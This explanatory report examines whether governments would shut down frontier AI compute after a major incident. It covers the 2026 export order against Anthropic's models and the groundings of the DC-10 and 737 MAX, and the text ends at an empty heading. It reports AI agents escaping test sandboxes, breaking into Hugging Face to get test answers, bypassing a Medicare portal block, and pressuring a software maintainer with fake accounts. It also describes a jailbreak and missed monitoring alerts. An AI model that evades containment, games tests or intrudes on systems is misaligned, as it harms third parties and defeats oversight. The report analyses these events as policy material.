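# Would a major AI incident lead governments to shut down frontier computing, and for how long?

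## What would a government shutdown of frontier compute involve?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build them using enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. A government shutdown of frontier compute would be a binding order to stop some or all of that computing. A US order in June 2026 had this effect on a narrow scale, and members of Congress have proposed much broader orders. People call all of these shutdowns, although taking one chatbot offline has little in common with stopping a whole industry.

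### Chips, data centres and models

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers a little at a time until the network predicts well. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running a model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Most training and inference happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first developed to render graphics and that suit the arithmetic of AI unusually well. People often use "GPU" loosely for other AI chips too, such as Google's TPUs.

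Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in a data centre with its own heavy power supply and cooling. A single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but serving the public means running many copies at once. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), puts OpenAI's computing fleet at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough power for about 1.5 million American homes. Over that year, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for inference, which served about a billion users.

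OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government that wants to shut down an AI company's computers will therefore often have to go to the cloud provider that owns them. Epoch AI calculates that these four providers and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Regulators take an interest in chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to hold on to. Data, algorithms and weights copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a file that has spread. A chip is an object. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that officials can count them and measure their speed, and that whoever holds a chip can cut off its user by disconnecting it. Very few firms can make them, either. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the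 world's advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and in early 2024 the American firm Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's position has probably loosened since. Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

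Restricting compute would still be an imprecise way to control frontier AI. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which programs it runs, and most data centres mix AI with ordinary computing. Much AI computing is also not frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI chips are probably doing something other than work for the leading laboratories. A cap on the computing power that goes into a model would have a further weakness. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the initial phase of training accounted for 90–99% of that computing power, and its size was a fair guide to what a model could do. Epoch AI finds that this guide is becoming steadily less reliable, because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages that official calculations often leave out.

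### What counts as a large-scale incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, sets a threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which is a usable measure of an incident's size. The bill applies these figures to conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, but they work equally well for deliberate harm. The threshold is fairly low. A bad coach crash can kill ten people, and governments do not respond by closing motorways for a year. An AI incident that passes the threshold is large enough to force officials to respond, but may still be far too small to make them stop an industry.

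The cause of an AI incident matters as well as its size, because it determines whom the government can usefully order to act. In an accident, a system fails at the job its operator gave it. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm. In a loss of control, an AI system acts by itself and human oversight no longer constrains it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study of emergency power cuts, that accidents and misuse both leave an owner whom the government can order to act. If a system is no longer under its operator's control, there may be nobody who can carry out the order. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*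 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

In one invented case, a contractor uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to manage staff logins and schedules for sixty hospitals in four states. One night the agent locks doctors and nurses out of patient records and drug cabinets. Ambulances divert, surgeons cancel operations, and fourteen patients die within two days. The agent may have misapplied a security rule, which would make this an accident. An extortion gang may have been steering it, or it may have been pursuing an aim nobody had given it and ignoring commands to stop. Officials would have to decide what to order on the first morning, before anyone knew the cause.

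### Five kinds of shutdown

The narrowest order requires a developer to stop running one model for customers, who notice within hours. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. That evening, the landing page of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, listed one of the two as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

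In the hospital case, withdrawal would stop the agent at once if it ran through the developer's own service. It would also switch off every other product built on the same model, possibly including tools that the hospitals needed for the recovery. But the developer may have no operational control over the agent, as when a firm licenses a model's weights, adapts them and runs the result on rented machines, an arrangement described by Colgan and colleagues. Officials would then have to send their order to the contractor. If the agent used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the government could stop this contractor but could not withdraw the model. Open-weight models also limit how long withdrawing a closed model would be effective. The best of them trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so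 if a government withdrew a leading model for its hacking skill, a comparable one might be free to download within a year.

Stopping one company's training is a different measure, and outsiders could easily miss it because every existing product would keep working. The company would have to end its training runs, and its cloud providers might have to refuse new ones. Engineers, investors and the cloud providers would notice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. A compulsory pause would be harder to draft because smaller-scale research can use so much computing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training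 runs. An order that covered only the big runs would therefore leave most of the company's research computing untouched. It also wouldn't help the hospitals, since the agent is a finished model. Officials would have a reason to give the order only if they thought that the fault lay in how the company makes its models and that the next one would be worse.

Closing a data centre would fall to the building's operator, who would have to power down the machines or cut their network connections. Every tenant would notice immediately, including those with no connection to AI. Unlike withdrawing the model, closure could help the hospitals even if nobody could control the software any longer, provided that the agent was running in a single known place. That condition is hard to meet. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the sites that could host an agent are, as Colgan and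 colleagues observe, more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Closure might also cut the hospitals off from their own records if they rented space in the same building.

An order that cut the supply of chips would go to designers, manufacturers and exporters, and leave every installed chip running. Similarly, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would freeze the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States and forbid exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Chipmakers, builders and shareholders would feel the effects of such measures within days, but ordinary users might notice only months later, through slower service or higher prices.

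A halt to chip deliveries would have little effect at first, but the effect would grow quickly because most of the world's AI computing power was sold recently. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate and no chips wore out, the latest year's sales would make up about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold, and one more year of sales would multiply the total by 2.5. A year without deliveries would therefore leave the world with about 40% of the AI compute it would otherwise have had. The halt would not affect the agent in the hospitals, which already has its chips.

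The widest order is a moratorium on all frontier work, which would require every developer to stop building more capable models and cloud providers to stop hosting that work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has its rules and reviews in place. It would also ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes further and proposes an international halt to both the development and deployment of frontier models. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced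 AI to end in catastrophe by default.

A moratorium on development alone would let the public keep its chatbots, and people might notice only that new ones had stopped appearing. Despite its breadth, it would also leave the hospital agent online. If a moratorium covered deployment, something like a billion people would lose a service on the same day. Officials who wanted both to stop the harm and to prevent a repeat would need at least two orders, and they might lift them at very different times.

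### Temporary and durable halts

An end date is the clearest sign that a halt is temporary, but most proposals and pauses so far have lacked a firm one. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", a minimum with no maximum. Anthropic's delay also has no maximum, since the company says it will extend the pause if security work falls short by January. An emergency order under the House bill would have no end date.

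If a halt has no end date, its length depends on the return condition, the test that someone must meet before the activity resumes. These conditions differ greatly in who can meet them. A government could end the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar by setting up the new agency and finishing its rules. Under the data-centre bill, Congress would first have to pass laws on product approval, job losses, electricity bills, climate and union labour, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. If Congress failed to agree, the moratorium would continue indefinitely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have backed a ban on superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but it is not obvious who would certify that this test had been met. Barnett and Scher would lift their halt once the field had justified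 confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk. They accept that this might take decades, so a formally provisional halt would in practice be permanent for any company and for most careers.

The rules that remain after a halt also matter. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would lift, but the ban on superintelligence would stay, and companies would need the new agency's final approval before releasing a model to the public. A halt is usefully called temporary if it has an end date or a condition that some identifiable body can realistically meet, and if most of the earlier activity may then resume. It is durable if it has neither, or if the rules that follow prevent most of that activity from resuming. Many real cases would mix the two. In the hospital case, officials might let the withdrawn model return after three weeks, once an outside tester had confirmed a repair,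 but permanently forbid AI agents to control drug cabinets. Nearly all of the model's users would have had only a short interruption, while companies that sell agents to hospitals would have permanently lost part of their market.

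## What have governments done after AI incidents so far?

Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 each forced a leading AI product offline at short notice, and both products returned within a month. Nobody had died or reported large losses in either case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers. This was more serious, but no government appears to have ordered a halt in response.

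In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other people. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the leak, the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked its Italian users, and the authority then gave the company a list of required changes. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after about four weeks, with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. OpenAI therefore knew which law it had allegedly broken and what it had to do to restore service. Anthropic had much less of this information when the US government acted against it three years later.

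### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI system unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In tests it found critical vulnerabilities in internet infrastructure that human programmers had missed for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and officials and bankers began to worry about hacking campaigns run by AI. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show new frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release.

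A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such letters let the department impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic let foreign nationals use either model without a licence. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The restriction applied "until further notice", with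 no stated condition for lifting it. Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order came after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to yield a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

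Anthropic thought the finding was minor. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the company repeated the exercise with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On the night of the order, Anthropic also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

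The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing unit. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

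The better argument for the order is that dangerous jailbreaks might have followed. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour at once. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that dangerous jailbreaks were about to appear. If the officials were right, waiting for proof would have meant waiting until attackers had a working jailbreak. This fear is reasonable, but it would apply to any very capable model with imperfect safeguards, and it's hard to see how Anthropic could have disproved it.

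The order quickly met opposition. On June 18, members of the House questioned its basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated remote use of a model as an export, and lawyers dispute whether it is one.

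### How the models came back

Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company is hard to value when its best product could suddenly become unavailable. The government had to consider the damage to confidence in American AI. Allies had also lost a tool they were using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

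On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. The likely reason is that anyone could sign up for Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 would go only to organisations that officials could name. On June 30, after the order had been in force for 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

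Officials never published a test that Anthropic had to pass. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when he withdrew the controls, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risks of the technology ending up with hostile users. The change in the meantime was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to detect and block dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, so the June order still slightly inconveniences programmers who use Fable 5 for ordinary debugging.

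Anthropic also made the government four promises, with no end date. It will give officials early access to new models and their safeguards to test before a broad release. It will tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic and the government had already been testing models together for nearly two years. But the company had strong reasons to offer more in June than it would have in May.

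On June 26, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. This was almost certainly OpenAI, since DW reports that GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July only after a delay requested by the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 executive order. The scheme was still formally voluntary, but every developer had seen what might happen to a company that refused. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

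### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know whose agents they were and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

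OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no direct access to the internet. The agents got out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Nobody had asked for the break-in, so the case is closer to a loss of control than to an ordinary accident, although OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing.

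The incident did limited harm. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. Such tampering would have been much worse, because a corrupted file could have spread to many other companies. As of its July 16 statement, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer's data. Neither company gave a figure for the cost in its account, but nothing in either account suggests a loss anywhere near the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

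OpenAI could have stopped the tests sooner. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to end. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7 after some repairs. The next day the agents found a different weakness, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The pause of about two days was also too short, because OpenAI fixed the fault it knew about and restarted before it understood what the agents had been doing.

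After the breach, OpenAI went much further. On July 20 it stopped the hacking evaluation. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work on the family of research models involved and had locked away their weights. On July 25 it ended all training and inference on the model mainly responsible and on the models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the research family. It accepted that tighter controls would slow its research. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale, and customers noticed no interruption. Both OpenAI's July disclosure and its longer report present these steps as the company's own decisions, and neither mentions a government order.

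In Washington, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill on July 23, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not press for punishment and investigated the incident together with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

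### More incidents, and more places to look

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to search their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to CTV News' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was one of the models responsible. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Mythos 5 only a month earlier, and there is no sign that it considered restoring them.

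The next disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its own evaluations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In one July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the British government first needed to fix its own testing.

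Australia was the first country to report that an AI agent had broken into one of its government's systems. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics website run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its request for information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. These held aggregate statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a department's generic address.

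Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the OpenAI data breach unacceptable and complained directly to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and said an inquiry would consider criminal charges. It also closed the statistics portal and moved its data to a safer system, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. The government did not close OpenAI's service. Albanese instead used the breach to argue for international standards, telling the United Nations that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

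American agencies had been affected too. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that an OpenAI agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website for civil rights data. Another agent took data from the Census Bureau's site using login details it had found online. OpenAI said that none of these incidents was a breach. Meta and Google have had similar trouble, and in every case the developer learned what its agents had done only afterwards. Altman said in late September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event OpenAI had found.

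### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Under the accord, companies that build frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord specifically mentions models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*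 connects this to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement. Amodei was more cautious, telling reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

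The accord was still a change for this administration. Trump had dismissed predictions of AI catastrophe as a hoax, and Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Auditors with proper access might also have caught OpenAI's problem in June, when its own staff saw an alert and let the test continue. But nothing in the accord allows anyone outside a company to stop a test or a model. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

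### Why a suspicion led to an order and a breach did not

The US government appears to have had its priorities backwards, because it stopped a model in June that somebody might misuse but stopped nothing in July, when models had broken into a company's servers.

Part of the explanation is legal convenience. The Commerce Department already had a way to restrict exports by letter, and Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials could therefore act on the same day a concern arose. They had no comparable tool for dealing with a laboratory whose experiment had escaped. Australia was in a weaker position still, with "no federal oversight of AI models", according to the AI evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson. But the law can't be the whole explanation in the American case. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were both involved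 in the summer's incidents, and foreigners were using both. The department had sent a letter about Mythos 5 in June and could have sent another in July. The June letter already relied on a new and doubtful reading of the law, so legal doubts probably didn't stop officials from sending a second.

Officials may also have pushed harder because they were hostile to Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking skills.

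Two later events count against hostility as the main cause. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so its worry about hacking extended beyond one company. And when Anthropic admitted on July 30 that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems, officials who wanted to hurt the company had a far better excuse than the Amazon report, but they did not use it. A simpler reading is that the order punished Anthropic for refusing a request. OpenAI agreed to a delay, while Anthropic, at least in Sacks's account, had refused to withdraw Fable 5. According to Bove, Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. By the end of July, Anthropic was cooperating too. If this reading is right, a company that cooperates after an incident can expect an informal request instead of a formal order.

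It also mattered who was harmed. The main victim in July was another AI company, which forgave OpenAI almost at once and praised its cooperation. The Australian government was less forgiving, but it had lost only statistics that it described as not particularly sensitive and later published. No patients, passengers or bank customers were demanding a shutdown. In June, the fear was that foreign states and criminals would harm everyone who depends on American software, and national security officials are used to acting on that kind of threat before it materialises. The summer's incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a government would respond to an AI accident that killed people.

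The explanation that fits best is that the two incidents raised different questions about the product on sale. Fable 5 was available to the public, and the Amazon report cast doubt on its safeguards. The longer it stayed online, the more time attackers had to find a better jailbreak. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had removed the safeguards on purpose, so the breach was poor evidence about the version customers were using. OpenAI had also begun to shut down the research model before it told the public that the model existed. An order on July 21 to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol would have hurt customers without making OpenAI's tests safer.

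An order against OpenAI's research model would have been more useful, but only if it had come weeks earlier, while the agents were still active. Officials could restrict Fable 5 by name because Anthropic had launched it publicly three days before. OpenAI's model had no customers or launch date, only a small number of OpenAI employees used it, and the company did not connect it to the break-in until a week after the agents had finished.

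## How are aircraft, oil wells and driverless cars stopped after accidents?

Regulators of airliners, offshore oil and driverless cars license an activity before it starts and can suspend the licence when something goes wrong. US officials lacked this power over OpenAI's research model. American regulators have used it against the DC-10 airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and the robotaxi company Cruise. They issued each order between three and 38 days after the accident that prompted it. The two airliners and the drilling rigs were operating again within two years. Cruise never regained its permits to run driverless cars in California, and its owner gave up on robotaxis.

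### The DC-10

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. An airliner needs a type certificate, which records the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) finding that its design meets federal safety standards. The FAA could therefore ground every DC-10 in the country by suspending that one certificate, but it did not do so until twelve days after the crash.

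At first the agency preferred inspections, and three days after the crash it told airlines to check the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, and to ground any unchecked plane. Most planes were soon flying again. Suspicion then fell on a maintenance shortcut. American Airlines had been using a forklift to remove each engine and pylon in one piece, which could crack the pylon. The shortcut saved 200 hours of labour, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

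A passengers' association asked a federal court to ground the whole DC-10 fleet. One judge refused because of the disruption to travellers. A second, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the grounding, reasoning that passengers could suffer irreparable damage while "all the airlines lose is money", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. He suspended his order on the evening of June 5 so that the FAA could argue its case. About an hour and a half later, officials learned of cracks in planes on which mechanics had apparently never used a forklift, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, by the agency's historian Kraus (2023). Early the next morning, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, suspended the DC-10's type certificate.

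Bond needed only a reason to believe that the DC-10 might not meet the standards, not proof that its design was faulty. The suspension would last until he found that the plane met them. This low standard of proof mattered because the evidence that persuaded him was partly wrong. The FAA later traced the new cracks on the American Airlines planes to maintenance, according to the D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). But the investigation that followed found problems at McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer. Kraus reports that 31 aircraft had pylons with loose, failed or missing fasteners, and that the company's original safety analysis had several gaps.

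Bond restored the certificate on July 13, after 37 days. Before flying again, airlines had to inspect the pylons and improve the system that warns pilots of a stall, a sudden loss of lift. They then had to repeat some inspections every 100 flying hours. The FAA let the plane return once the danger looked manageable, before all the engineering work was done. It did not require a second stall-warning device, for the co-pilot, until 1980.

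European regulators had grounded their countries' DC-10s after the US order, but agreed on an inspection programme and began restoring certificates on June 19. The FAA still refused to let those planes land in the United States. Several foreign airlines sued, and in 1981 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban had broken the Chicago Convention, a treaty that obliges countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if they meet minimum standards. By then the DC-10 had been back in service for two years.

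### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA led the world in 1979, but in 2019 it was among the last regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, and the model kept flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In the first days after the second crash, though, investigators knew little more than that two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off.

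China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on March 11, citing the similarity of the accidents and a policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The order covered 96 aircraft, and Indonesia grounded the model at about the same time, as Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reports. On March 12 the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane the next day, hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring it, according to Miller and Gillies (2019), in *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*. President Trump had also called for a ban.

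The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from wreckage and better satellite tracking that the crashes might share a cause. The evidence was real, and the FAA would probably have grounded the plane within days whatever other countries did. But their decisions had made waiting very damaging to its credibility, because a regulator that vouches almost alone for its own country's product soon looks like the manufacturer's advocate. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat.

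The order had no end date. It would stay in force until the administrator decided it was no longer needed to address an emergency, so the FAA had to work out what Boeing must do. The agency and outside reviewers identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, and the FAA then tested how it performed during failures, audited the code and ran certification flights, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The administrator took the new pilot training and flew the plane for two hours. He lifted the order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, but airlines still had to modify each plane and train its pilots before it could carry passengers.

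Investigators identified MCAS as a suspect within weeks, so the search for a cause doesn't explain the delay. The pandemic and the scale of the redesign explain some of it. The FAA's damaged reputation probably added to it, because the agency had to convince people who no longer trusted it. A report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, joined a panel that reviewed how the FAA had approved the plane's flight controls. Other countries also decided for themselves when to let the plane return. Brazil cleared it about a week after the FAA did, and Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry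 passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

### Deepwater drilling

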